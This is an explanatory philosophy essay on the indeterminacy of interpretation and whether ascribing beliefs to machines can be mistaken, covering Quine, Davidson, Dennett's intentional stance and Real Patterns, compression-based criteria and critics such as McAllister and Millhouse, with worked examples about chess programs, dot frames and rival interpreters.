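# Indeterminacy of Interpretation and Whether Attributing a Mind to a Machine Can Be Mistaken

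## Reading beliefs off behaviour, and why the reading may not be unique

People who play chess against a computer often say that it "wants" to protect its queen. The remark is useful because it leads them to expect that the program will probably pull the queen back when a bishop attacks it, and probably won't trade it for a knight. Yet the program is a set of instructions running on a chip, and in principle an engineer could explain every move without mentioning wants. What would make the remark false? It might be false if no line of the code refers to guarding the queen, or only if the program keeps giving its queen away. Or the remark might just be a convenient way of talking that is neither true nor false.

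Indeterminacy of interpretation is the thesis that two interpretations of a system can attribute different beliefs and desires to it and account for its behaviour equally well, with no further fact that makes one right and the other wrong. The philosopher W. V. Quine defended a version of the thesis about translation in 1960. His student Donald Davidson extended it to speakers' beliefs, and Daniel Dennett extended it to anything whose behaviour people can predict by treating it as a rational agent, including machines.

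### What a belief is, and where to look for one

Philosophers call beliefs, desires and intentions *propositional attitudes*. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, such as that it will rain soon. People can take different attitudes to the same proposition. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, explains that one person may believe that it will rain soon while another hopes or fears that it will. The attitude matters as much as the proposition for machines too. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that an AI system that believes a war or an earthquake has occurred is very different from one that has that outcome as its goal. He also suggests that a log of a chess program's attitudes might contain the goal of winning the game, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win it,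 and then the goal of making that move.

A person's behaviour depends on their beliefs and desires in combination. Someone who thinks it will rain soon may run outside if there is washing on the line, and may stay put if there isn't, or if they like getting wet. So nobody can infer one belief from one piece of behaviour without assuming a good deal about the person's other beliefs and desires. In this debate, an interpretation is the whole set of attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, that an interpreter assigns to a person, animal or machine to explain and predict what it does.

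In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described two views of what it is to have a belief. On the first, believing that there is milk in the fridge is like having a virus. It is an internal matter that outsiders can make good guesses about, and a sufficiently advanced brain science could confirm those guesses. On the second, having a belief is more like having style or talent, and whether someone has it depends partly on the interests of the person asking. Dennett drew on both views, holding that belief is perfectly objective but that we can find it only by adopting a certain strategy for predicting behaviour and seeing how well the strategy works.

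### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, had already described the strategy through the example of a player trying to guess a chess computer's next move.

The player could adopt the *physical stance*, which means finding out the machine's exact physical state and using the laws of nature to trace the input energies through the circuits until the reply comes out on paper. This would work in principle, though Dennett thought it a "pointless and herculean labor". People mostly use the physical stance on computers when something has broken, for example to predict that a machine full of flood water won't start.

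The *design stance* is usually easier to adopt, because it ignores the physics and relies on what the thing is for. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Likewise, a player who knew the chess program could work out its move by following its instructions, provided that nothing malfunctioned. But Dennett judged in 1971 that the best chess programs were already too complex for their own designers to predict this way.

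That leaves the *intentional stance*. The player treats the computer as a rational agent, asks what information it has about the board and what its goals are, works out the best move given both, and predicts that the computer will make it. The prediction rests on an extra assumption, called the rationality assumption, that the machine works as its designers intended and that they designed it well enough to choose sensible moves. An interpreter starts by assuming the system is fully rational, and lowers the estimate when it blunders.

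The same method works outside chess. Dennett imagined a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. If we suppose that it has noticed both and wants to eat and avoid danger, we know which way it will go. In the 1981 paper he gave the general rules. We should attribute to a system belief in the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available, along with a desire for whatever it takes to be good for it. Attributing false beliefs or strange desires requires a special explanation.

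Stated this loosely, the recipe applies to everything. Dennett's example was the lectern in the room where he was speaking. One could say that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, and correctly predict that it will stay put. But everyone already knew that, and had chosen the beliefs and desires to fit. Dennett therefore required that the intentional stance give us predictive power we could not in practice get by other means. It does so for people, most animals and good chess programs. Thermostats are a marginal case, since an engineer can understand one completely without mentioning beliefs. Dennett saw no point between a thermostat and a person at which real belief begins, but he held that where the strategy works reliably and over a great range of behaviour, the system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

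This makes Dennett an *interpretationist*. Interpretationists hold that having beliefs and desires consists in being well interpretable as having them, so there is no separate inner item for the interpreter to detect. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) cite William Child's 1994 distinction between two versions of the view. *Pure* interpretationists hold that being interpretable as having certain beliefs is enough for having them, while *supplemented* interpretationists also require some further condition. The pure version may imply that thermometers have beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini read Dennett as responding to such cases by requiring that talk of beliefs and desires explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does.

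None of this guarantees that there is only one good interpretation. Dennett acknowledged that no interpretation of anyone will work perfectly, and that two rival schemes might be about equally good and better than all the others. He thought this possibility was important in theory but negligible in practice for human beings, because they are complicated enough to rule out most rivals. He got the idea that rivals can survive all the evidence from Quine.

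### Quine's rabbit and Davidson's emerald

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has learned, with no interpreters or related languages to help. A rabbit runs past, a local speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

To test the guess, the linguist has to say "Gavagai?" in various situations and see whether the speaker agrees. That requires knowing the local words for yes and no. The linguist has heard "Evet" and "Yok" in reply to questions but can't tell which is which, so the linguist repeats the speaker's own remarks back. If the speaker mostly answers "Evet", it probably means yes. The linguist can then gather evidence until confident that the speaker agrees to "Gavagai?" in just those situations in which the linguist would agree to "Rabbit?".

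A second linguist proposes that "gavagai" means an undetached part of a rabbit. Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one, so every yes and every no fits this translation as well as it fits the first. Pointing to the ear, then to the foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one helps only if the linguist has already translated the local phrase for "is the same as". The second linguist can take that phrase to mean "is part of the same rabbit as" and so also expect a yes, because a change in one entry of the dictionary makes up for a change in another.

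Quine generalised from cases like this. He claimed that two translation manuals for a language could both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and still contradict each other in countless places. He thought that the only facts about what words mean are facts about how people use them, and since those facts fit both manuals, no further fact makes one of them the correct one.

Davidson turned this into a claim about minds, and called his version of the problem *radical interpretation*. The interpreter again starts from nothing, and notices that a speaker holds the sentence "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby. A speaker holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe about the world. The interpreter could work out either one from the other, but knows neither, and the evidence supplies only the two combined. To get started, Davidson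 relied on the principle of charity, which is close to Dennett's rationality assumption. The interpreter should make the speaker as intelligible as possible, which normally means supposing that someone who says "Es regnet" in the rain believes that it is raining.

Charity lets interpretation begin, but it does not always lead to a single interpretation. Ali Hossein Khani gives Davidson's example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*. A speaker calls emeralds "blue". One interpreter takes "blue" to mean green, and so credits the speaker with a true belief about emeralds. Another takes "blue" to mean blue and concludes that the speaker falsely believes emeralds are blue. Both interpreters can remain consistent, and in Davidson's view nothing in the world settles which is right.

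Here the two interpretations disagree about both what a person believes and what their words mean. Different combinations of beliefs and desires can similarly explain the same behaviour, even in a system that doesn't talk. A chess program that avoids exchanging queens may want to keep its queen for its own sake, or it may want only to win and believe that exchanging queens loses games. Further games might or might not fit one description better than the other.

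The result did not worry Davidson. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature without casting doubt on whether the temperature is real. Dennett came to think that rival interpretations could differ more deeply than the two scales do.

### Missing evidence and missing facts

We may be unable to choose between interpretations for two different reasons, which are easy to confuse. The first is *underdetermination*, where the evidence doesn't show which account is right, though there may well be a fact about it. Suppose two spectators watch a chess program bring its queen out early in ten games. One says the program copies its openings from a stored list, and the other says it works out each opening afresh. Ten games may not settle the question, but it has an answer, because the program's files either contain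 such a list or they don't.

Quine made a stronger claim about "gavagai", known as *indeterminacy*. He held that even if the two linguists knew every fact about what the speaker says and would say in any circumstances, there would still be no fact that made one of them right and the other wrong.

Noam Chomsky objected in 1968 that translation seemed no worse off than physics, where rival theories can also fit the same evidence and nobody concludes that there is no physical world. Quine replied that Chomsky had missed a difference, because conflicting translations would both still fit even if we chose one of the rival physical theories, as scientists do in practice, and treated everything in it as settled. A. W. Moore defines the difference in *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*. When two incompatible accounts fit all possible evidence,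 the choice between them is merely underdetermined if some fact makes one true and the other false, and indeterminate if no fact does. Moore's examples of mere underdetermination include theories that give the universe different geometries and compensate with different claims about how bodies shrink and stretch as they move.

Much then depends on which facts the interpreter may use. According to Chalmers, Davidson allowed his interpreter only behaviour, while the philosopher David Lewis, in 1974, allowed all the physical facts about the person. For an AI system, Chalmers would add the algorithm, the network's weights and the pattern of activity inside it. Two interpretations that fit a machine's behaviour equally well might therefore not fit these internal facts equally well. Whether an interpretationist should take the internal facts into account is a further question.

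### Three verdicts on saying too much

Suppose someone watching the chess program says not only that it wants to protect its queen but also that it hopes to humiliate its opponent. Most people would call this excessive. It is an *over-attribution*, which ascribes to a system more mental states, or more definite ones, than it has. People make the same complaint when others say that an AI system believes, wants or intends something. The complaint could mean three different things.

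The remark could simply be a factual error, because the program has no such hope. This verdict is natural for someone who thinks of beliefs and desires as inner states, but interpretationists can accept it too. Dennett insisted in 1981 that although we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, the facts about how well it would succeed are "perfectly objective".

Or the remark could be neither true nor false. Dennett thought this happens when people seem to hold contradictory beliefs or to be deceiving themselves. He rejected the view that such a person must have some particular set of beliefs that our methods fail to detect, and compared describing those beliefs to drawing the wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier. If one good interpretation of the chess program includes the hope and an equally good one leaves it out, perhaps there is no fact about the hope either. But even if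 no fact decides whether the remark is true, it does not automatically follow that the remark is neither true nor false. Moore reads Quine as holding that one of two rival translations can be true even though no fact makes it so, and expects many readers to find that absurd.

Finally, the remark could be less useful than another description, without being true or false. In 1971 Dennett wrote that the decision to treat a computer as having beliefs and desires is pragmatic and "not intrinsically right or wrong". At that stage he claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires helps us to predict such machines, and he thought the predictions would be the same whether we spoke of the computer's beliefs or of its information store. On this view the spectator has chosen a poor description, because talk of humiliation doesn't help us predict any move that talk of winning wouldn't. Dennett also wrote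 that one can always decline to take the intentional stance towards the computer "and accept its checkmates", so the spectator isn't obliged to use the better description.

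## How a noisy pattern can be real

If the chess program's wants are only a convenient way of talking, it is puzzling that we can keep predicting its moves by talking this way. To explain this, Dennett (1991) argued in *Real Patterns* that when we predict people or chess programs from their beliefs and desires, we exploit a pattern in their behaviour that exists whether or not anyone notices it. The pattern can exist even if the behaviour fits it only roughly.

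Dennett had earlier compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract points that physicists use in calculations. The comparison settled little, because his critics disagreed about centres of gravity too. Peter Smith thought it obvious that they are useful fictions, while Fred Dretske thought it obvious that they are real. Dennett replied with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. This point is as well defined as any centre of gravity, but useless. He thought centres of gravity deserve to count as real because they help people describe real forces. To say something equally definite about beliefs, he turned to a simpler case.

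### Six frames of dots

Dennett printed six frames, labelled A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. His program printed every row as ten black dots, ten white, ten black and so on, which without noise gives five black squares separated by white gaps. He named this pattern *bar code*. The program also added random noise, which Dennett set at 1% in frame D, 10% in B, 25% in A and C, 33% in E and 50% in F. At 50% a dot is as likely to be wrong as right, and frame F looks like television static.

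Dennett denied that bar code is present but hidden in frame F, even though the same program produced it. He thought a pattern is by definition something that could be recognised, so an "indiscernible pattern" is close to a contradiction. But what can be recognised depends on who is looking. Human eyes are good at edges, so most people see the squares in frame B at once. Hardly anyone would notice a pattern if the same 900 dots were written as hexadecimal digits, one for each group of four. Similarly, expert chess players can memorise a position from a real game at a glance but do much worse when the pieces are placed at random, while novices find both equally hard.

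Dennett therefore wanted a test that doesn't depend on anyone's eyesight. Suppose you have to send a frame to someone else. You can always send the *bit map*, a list that gives the colour of each dot in turn and takes 900 bits. For frame D you can send a shorter description, saying that there are ten rows of ninety, ten black then ten white and so on, except for dots 57, 88 and a few others. In 1975 the mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a series as random if the smallest program that can specify it to a computer has about as many bits as the series itself. Conversely, Dennett counts a pattern in some data as real if there is a description of the data more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

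A sender and receiver could agree on names beforehand and send only the letter "F", but Dennett pointed out that a general system would need a name for every possible 900-dot frame. There are 2^900 such frames, so the longest names would take as many bits as the bit map.

### What the exceptions cost

Dennett gave no figures for the savings, but they are easy to work out from his noise ratios, and the calculation below is not his. There are two obvious ways to record the exceptions. One is to list their positions, as in Dennett's example. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits. The other is to use the most efficient code possible, which on average needs about 900 × H(p) bits, where p is the share of wrong dots and H is a quantity called binary entropy:

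H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is near zero when almost every dot obeys the rule, and reaches 1 when half of them break it.

| Frame | Noise | Wrong dots (expected) | Bits for a plain list | Bits for an efficient code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 2,970 | 823 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

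A plain list is shorter than the bit map only for frame D. It saves nothing for frame B, which has 10% noise, although anyone can see the squares there. The efficient code is shorter than the bit map for every frame except F. Whether the data count as compressible therefore depends on the code. Dennett deals with this by allowing any code at all, "whether or not anyone can concoct it." A well-known theorem also limits the dependence, since switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest description by no more than a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between them.

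For small amounts of data, though, a fixed number of bits can matter. In frame E, the efficient code saves only 77 bits, and the description also has to state the bar code rule. If the rule takes more than 77 bits, which is under ten letters of ordinary computer text, bar code isn't a real pattern in frame E. But Dennett described each frame as a window on a much larger body of data. In a frame a hundred times the size, the rule would take about the same number of bits and the code would save about 7,700, so bar code would easily count as a real pattern.

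These figures assume that the noise is truly random, but Dennett's noise came from a computer's "random" number generator, which he noted is really a short program. Someone who knew that program and its starting number could reproduce frame F exactly by printing bar code and then changing the same dots. If those instructions take fewer than 900 bits, frame F has a short description that includes bar code, so on a strict reading of the criterion, the pattern Dennett thought had vanished may still be there. Tossing coins to decide which dots to change would have avoided this problem.

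A pattern either meets the criterion or doesn't, but compression can save more or less space. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse showed this in *Really Real Patterns* (2021) with six increasingly noisy images, each 65 KB uncompressed. Their compressed sizes, from least to most noisy, were 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces these results.

### Jones, Brown and the price of accuracy

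We often don't need an exact copy of a pattern. Dennett distinguished three attitudes to the noise in frame A: we may want every exception listed, want to know only that the frame is bar code with 25% noise, or ignore the noise and call it bar code. If we care only about the amount of noise, frames A and C show the same pattern, though they differ dot by dot. Cosma Shalizi, in his Bactra Review of *Brainchildren*, points out that when we don't need an exact copy, even pure randomness is easy to compress, since we can model coin tossing by tossing a coin.

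Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, who tolerate different amounts of noise when betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses bar code as it appears in frame E and expects to be wrong about a third of the time. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a much more complicated rule that is wrong only about 5% of the time. Brown calls Jones's pattern a "mere appearance". Jones replies that he would be broke if it were an illusion, but he is getting rich.

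A made-up example shows how Jones could be right. Suppose Jones and Brown each bet a pound per dot, at even odds, against someone who thinks the dots are random. Jones gains 34p a dot on average and Brown gains 90p. But Brown has to calculate a lot before each bet. If Jones can place three bets in the time Brown needs for one, he makes an average of £1.02 in the time Brown makes 90p.

Description length favours Brown more than these winnings do. Over 900 dots, it takes about 258 bits to record Brown's errors and about 823 to record Jones's. If Brown's extra rule takes 565 bits, the two descriptions are equally long. But the rule is recorded only once and saves bits on every new dot, so over 9,000 dots Brown's description would be more than 5,000 bits shorter, provided that the regularity continued. Jones's real advantage is speed, which description length doesn't measure.

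Dennett concluded that both patterns are real and that there may be no ground for calling one bettor right and the other wrong. Which pattern is preferable depends on how quickly someone can apply it, how dangerous mistakes are and how much effort they can spare. He saw the same trade-off in science, where engineers use Newton's mechanics for most purposes even though Einstein's is more accurate. But somebody who bet on bar code in a truly random frame F would only break even, and would be wrong to claim any success. Whether betting on a pattern is profitable is an objective fact, even if there is no such fact about which of the profitable patterns to use.

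### A chess player made of dots

Betting on dots is a long way from saying that a machine wants to win at chess. Dennett bridged the gap with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Horton Conway invented. It isn't a game that anyone wins. It runs on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off, and everything changes in steps. At each step a cell looks at its eight neighbours, so to speak:

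- If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is.
- If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next step.
- Otherwise the cell is off at the next step.

The rule is all the physics there is, with nothing hidden or left to chance, so anyone who applies it carefully can predict every cell perfectly. In Dennett's terms, the physical stance works here without noise.

Yet people who watch the grid soon stop talking about cells. Three cells in a row flip between horizontal and vertical for ever. A group of five, called a *glider*, changes shape and after four steps reappears one cell further along a diagonal. Another group, an *eater*, can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair itself. No cell ever moves, but it is much easier to say that the glider moved and the eater ate it. Predictions made this way need qualifications, such as "usually" or "unless something gets in the way", because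 stray cells can wreck a glider. The noise comes from describing the grid in terms of gliders and eaters, since the cells themselves always follow their rule.

Mathematicians have proved that gliders, eaters and similar parts could in principle form a universal computer, a machine able to run any program. William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing machine containing one would need about 10^13 cells. With cells a millimetre wide, a screen showing the machine would be about three kilometres across. Viewed from far enough away to see all of it, the machine would look like a hazy galaxy.

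A universal computer can run a chess program, so Dennett supposed that this one plays chess against itself. Someone who didn't know this would see only a glow. An observer who guessed it could first treat the gliders as symbols and predict the machine by following its program. They could then treat it as a chess player trying to achieve checkmate, and predict that the next stream of gliders will stand for "rook takes queen". The prediction could fail, because the chess program may play badly or debris may break the machine, but making it takes far less calculation than updating every cell. Dennett compared working out White's best move in your head with calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, which is roughly 10^18 updates. He thought we avoid as much calculation whenever we predict that a person will duck if someone throws a brick at them, instead of tracing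 the light to the eye and the signals through the nerves.

The prediction that White will take the queen leaves out most of the grid's detail, so nobody could redraw the grid from it. This saving differs somewhat from the kind Dennett measured in the frames, and is closer to calling frame A "bar code" and ignoring the rest. The prediction also relies on a key that translates streams of gliders into chess moves, and Dennett didn't count the key's length.

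The chess player in Life might or might not contain some part that stands for the goal of winning. Dennett thought the pattern could be real either way, unlike Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are sentence-like structures in the brain. For Fodor, a pattern in behaviour is real only if a cleaner version of it exists inside and picks up noise as it produces the behaviour. The six frames fit Fodor's picture, since Dennett's program did contain a perfect bar code. So Dennett produced more frames by nearly the reverse process. He scattered black dots most thickly around five centre lines, with no sharp edges. Then he repeatedly placed a slit three dots high at random and changed all the dots inside it to the majority colour. Edges gradually appeared, and the result looked like bar code, although he had not started from one. A careful observer could have told the difference, because the edges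 often fell a dot or so away from where bar code puts them. Dennett thought it could still be reasonable to ignore this and use the simpler description of the frames as noisy bar code.

Brons (2019) argues in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs* that the analogy with belief needs this second kind of case. The hiss on a sound recording has been there from the start. Brons thinks that beliefs are noisy in the same way, and that the clean pattern is an idealisation we see in them. If so, an engineer who searches a chess program's code and finds no line about guarding the queen hasn't yet shown that the program doesn't want to guard it.

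### Are there too many real patterns?

McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, objects that the search for real patterns has no natural end. Given any list of measurements, we can call any other list of the same length the pattern and whatever is left after subtracting it the noise. The two always add up to the data, so there are endlessly many ways to split it.

Measurements of sea height show a bulge of about twenty kilometres at the equator, which oceanographers explain by the Earth's rotation. The same measurements show that the sea is some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because the Earth's gravity is uneven, and that its height differs by about 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal. Scientists studying the bulge can treat the other two differences as noise, but all three have causes.

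McAllister then argues that neither of Dennett's tests separates real patterns from bogus ones. The first test is successful prediction. But any pattern fits new data with some noise, so a "failed" pattern is just one with more noise than before, and he thinks any cut-off would be arbitrary. The second test is compression. He points out that the same cause can produce the same pattern against different backgrounds, and that with enough noise a bogus pattern may compress the data better than a real one. He also argues that because the world causes the whole of the data, it must cause every part into which we can divide it, so if any pattern is real, all of them are.

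Some of this is unconvincing. Suppose I repeat your telephone number until it is as long as the list of sea heights, then subtract it from the list. If the sea had been different, the repeated number would have been the same and only the remainder would have changed, so the number carries no information about the sea. Nor is every cut-off arbitrary or chosen for convenience. With black and white dots, a pattern that is wrong half the time does no better than guessing.

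Compression is also harder to achieve than subtraction. There are so few short descriptions that fewer than one in 500,000 of all possible 900-dot frames could be shortened by even 20 bits. Dennett could accept that the same cause shows up against different backgrounds. His program printed bar code in both D and F, and he denied that the pattern survives in F. McAllister's argument counts against using compression to discover hidden causes, but Dennett needed compression only to show that there is some order in the data to exploit.

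The objection is stronger when the data really do contain a pattern. The first exception in frame D is dot 57, so dot 5 is black, as the bar code pattern predicts. Someone could still describe the frame as "bar code, except that dot 5 is white", then add a correction that dot 5 is black after all. This wastes perhaps 20 bits, and the whole description is still far shorter than 900 bits. By Dennett's criterion it describes a real pattern, and so do countless other descriptions with pointless additions. The spectator who says that a chess program wants to win and hopes to humiliate its opponent may also be making a pointless addition. The whole description predicts the moves well, but only because of the part about winning. Dennett's criterion alone doesn't show that the part about humiliation is false.

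James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter test in 2007. As McAllister reports it, a real pattern must support predictions and be more economical than the bit map, and no other real pattern may support the same predictions more economically. This rules out the pointless dot 5. But McAllister objects that the test allows at most one real pattern in any set of data, and that Ladyman and Ross give no reason to expect only one. The sea heights seem to be a counterexample. The test might also force us to choose between Jones and Brown, which Dennett thought unnecessary.

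Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, replies to the critics differently. She thinks those who invent perverse patterns expect too much from a bare definition, which was never meant to rule particular patterns in or out. That seems fair to Dennett, but something else must then show what is wrong with the pointless additions.

Millhouse proposes measuring how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a certain pattern. On his criterion, a pattern is well grounded if a short program could carry out the interpretation. In effect, he counts the length of the key that Dennett left out. The key will be simpler if the physical states we treat as the same resemble one another and differ from those we treat as different. In the Life machine, for example, it will be simpler if the glider streams that stand for "rook takes queen" look alike.

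Someone could defend the claim that a cooling stone is playing chess by writing a key on which the stone's first state means one move, its second state means the next, and so on through a whole game. But the key would have to list every move separately, so all the chess would be in the key. By contrast, one fixed key works for every move the Life machine makes. Millhouse had already dealt with rival readings of a computer in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (2019), where he also required an interpretation to predict correctly what would happen if the inputs were different. The chess reading of the stone fails this requirement too, since changing the opponent's move wouldn't change how the stone cools. The Santa Fe Institute summary of his later paper applies the idea to brain scans, which can seem to show activity even in a dead salmon.

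This is a good answer to the claim that all patterns are equally real, because most of McAllister's arbitrary splits need very long keys. It is less clear how the criterion handles ordinary computers. An operating system moves a program's data around in memory while the program runs, so a key that says which circuits represent the queen at each moment could be long, although nobody doubts that the chess program is running. Millhouse could reply that the key is still short compared with all the games it covers. The criterion also doesn't always decide between two interpretations. Jones needs a shorter key than Brown but accepts more errors, and Millhouse's measure of simplicity doesn't by itself determine how many extra errors we should accept for a shorter key.

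## How two interpretations of one agent can tie

Jones's rule for the dots was simple but often wrong, and Brown's was complicated but rarely wrong, so choosing between them meant weighing simplicity against accuracy. The choice is harder when two interpretations are equally simple and wrong equally often, but on different occasions. Dennett describes such a case in *Real Patterns*, where Jones and Brown return as interpreters of a woman called Ella.

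### Brown, Jones and Ella

Brown and Jones's patterns are now made up of beliefs and desires instead of dots, and these belong to Ella in particular, not to people of her type. Dennett's examples are her belief that she should get her queen out early and her desire to talk about football on Mondays. Brown and Jones agree on the general shape of her mind, but every interpretation is an idealisation, and they have idealised her differently, so they disagree about some of her particular beliefs. These differences usually hardly matter, but in one case Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't.

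Dennett sorted Brown's and Jones's predictions into several cases. When they agree and are right, both look good. When they agree and are wrong, both attribute the error to noise, having allowed for some errors from the start. When they disagree, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is. If a question has more than two possible answers, they can also disagree and both be wrong, as when Brown expects Ella to order the steak, Jones expects the lobster, and she orders soup.

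Dennett thought that even if Ella does kill herself, this need not be a decisive win for Brown. Brown has also been wrong about Ella, for instance over the steak and the lobster, and put those mistakes down to noise. Jones is no less principled if he does the same now. As long as both go on winning some of their disagreements, and neither can find a pattern in the wins that would help him improve, a single win doesn't show whose account is closer to the truth. Dennett granted, though, that the last moments before she acts would favour Brown.

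A death and a dinner can each count as one mistake, callous as that may seem, because higher stakes don't make a prediction better evidence. Ella's death matters so much because of what it means for her and the people who love her. The two men's confidence can make a prediction better evidence, though Dennett's argument leaves it out. If both are 87% sure of every prediction, the winner of any disagreement gains about 2.7 bits on the loser. Suppose instead that Brown put the chance of Ella's suicide at 60% and Jones put it at one in a thousand. Then Jones loses about 10 bits when she dies and Brown loses less than one, so Jones must win four ordinary disagreements to catch up. A dramatic success can therefore count for more than an ordinary one, though it doesn't have to be decisive.

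Jones can lose the argument by refusing to admit his mistake. He could insist that Ella never meant to die because she didn't believe the gun was loaded, having mistaken the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil because of a fantasy that itself needs explaining. Dennett thought that an interpretation that needs this kind of defence has been refuted. Comparing description lengths supports the same conclusion. Admitting an exception adds a few bits to Jones's description, while the story about the chocolates adds hundreds and doesn't help predict anything else Ella does.

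### Thermometers and trimmed bushes

John Haugeland remarked that Davidson was more of a realist about beliefs than Dennett. Dennett traced the difference to indeterminacy, which both accepted but Davidson thought harmless. Davidson compared two good interpretations of one person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers.

Davidson worked out the comparison for weights in *What Is Present to the Mind?*, the paper to which Dennett was replying. The Koh-i-Noor diamond weighs 109 carats, or as much as 490 grains of wheat. An object twice as heavy gets twice the number in either unit. We use numbers to keep track of how heavy things are compared with one another, and the numbers are not in the things themselves. Davidson thought we use our own sentences in a similar way to keep track of what other people believe. More than one set of sentences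 may do this equally well.

Two temperature scales can't conflict, because a formula converts every reading on one into a reading on the other. Switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius never changes whether a forecaster expects frost.

Some rival interpretations do tie. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one of Davidson's examples, the sentence "Rome is a city in Italy". One interpreter takes "Rome" to refer to Rome. Another takes it to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and takes "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. The two changes cancel out, so the sentence is true on both readings.

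The speaker who calls emeralds "blue" is already a harder case, because what he says is true on one interpretation and false on the other. Darmstadter, in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*, notes that on Quine's thesis rival translations of one sentence may differ in truth value, so they can differ by more than a change of scale. Still, both interpreters expect the man to call the next emerald "blue", whereas Brown and Jones disagree about what Ella will do.

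For this reason Dennett called the temperature analogy flawed. Engel (1995) explains in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett* that for Davidson, the fact of the matter is whatever stays the same across all the good interpretations, and two equally good ones can't differ in substance, whereas Dennett thinks they can. If we applied Davidson's test to Ella, her wish to talk about football would be a fact, since Brown and Jones both attribute it, but her intention to kill herself would not be, since only Brown does. Davidson might well have replied that an interpretation which missed that intention wasn't equally good. Dennett saw no serious obstacle to Davidson changing his analogy, but Davidson would then have to stop treating indeterminacy as trivial.

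Dennett preferred an image from Quine, who compared people who grow up speaking the same language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with twigs and branches that run differently inside each one. Quine's bushes stood for different speakers, but Dennett used them for two interpretations of one person. The elephant is the overall shape on which Brown and Jones agree, and the twigs are particular beliefs. The image slightly understates his point, because Quine's elephants look identical from outside, whereas Brown's and Jones's have a few twigs sticking out in different places, where the two men bet against each other.

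### One device, two machines

Two interpreters can also disagree about a system while agreeing on everything it will do. In a footnote, Dennett recalled his earlier example about Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a fixed table of rules. Two people agree exactly on how a device will behave, but they take it to be different Turing machines. Both think it occasionally makes errors, and they disagree about which outputs are the errors. Dennett wrote that the question of which machine it really is "has no answer".

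He didn't describe the device in the footnote, but a very simple one will do. Suppose it has twelve buttons, numbered 1 to 12, and a lamp that lights for 5 and for every number from 7 to 12. One person says the device tests whether a number is greater than 4 and gets 6 wrong. Another says it tests whether a number is greater than 6 and gets 5 wrong. The two rules are equally simple, and each has one exception. The obvious compromise, that the device tests whether a number is greater than 5, is worse than either because the device would then be wrong about both 5 and 6.

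Both interpreters can predict everything the lamp does because they have the same list of its outputs. They divide that list differently into pattern and noise, so they disagree about what the machine ought to do and what someone would have to change to repair it. No bet on the next button could reveal this disagreement. In Ella's case, Brown and Jones disagree both about which of her actions are out of character and about what she will do next.

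### A hundred predictions

An invented example shows what keeps such a tie going. Suppose that Brown and Jones each answer the same 100 yes/no questions about what Ella will do, with these results:

| | Jones right | Jones wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Brown right** | 80 | 7 |
| **Brown wrong** | 7 | 6 |

Each man is wrong 13 times in 100. Recording those errors with the efficient code used for the dots takes about 56 bits, so the two interpretations tie exactly if they are equally long. Each interpretation also looks good by Dennett's standard, because simply listing the 100 yes/no answers takes 100 bits.

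We could try to build a better interpretation that follows both where they agree and the right one where they disagree. It would be wrong only six times, and recording those errors takes about 33 bits. But it also needs a rule for when to follow which, so it is an improvement only if that rule takes fewer than 23 bits, about three letters of ordinary computer text.

No rule is likely to be that short. If we start from Brown's interpretation and list the seven questions on which to overrule him, the list takes about 34 bits. We could instead write out Jones's interpretation as well, which would show us the 14 questions on which they differ, and then use one bit for each to record whose answer to use. That leaves 9 bits to describe everything in Jones's interpretation that isn't in Brown's. With only 100 predictions, then, the combination takes more bits than the list.

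Suppose the disagreements follow a pattern in which Jones is right when Ella is in company and Brown is right when she is alone. Say that this rule and the parts of Jones's interpretation we need take 500 bits. That is far more than the 23 bits the combination saves over 100 predictions, but we state them only once and save another 23 bits with every further hundred. After about 2,200 predictions the savings equal the 500 bits, and over 10,000 the combination needs roughly 3,800 bits where Brown's or Jones's interpretation alone needs 5,600. More data has broken the tie in favour of a third interpretation, which combines the first two.

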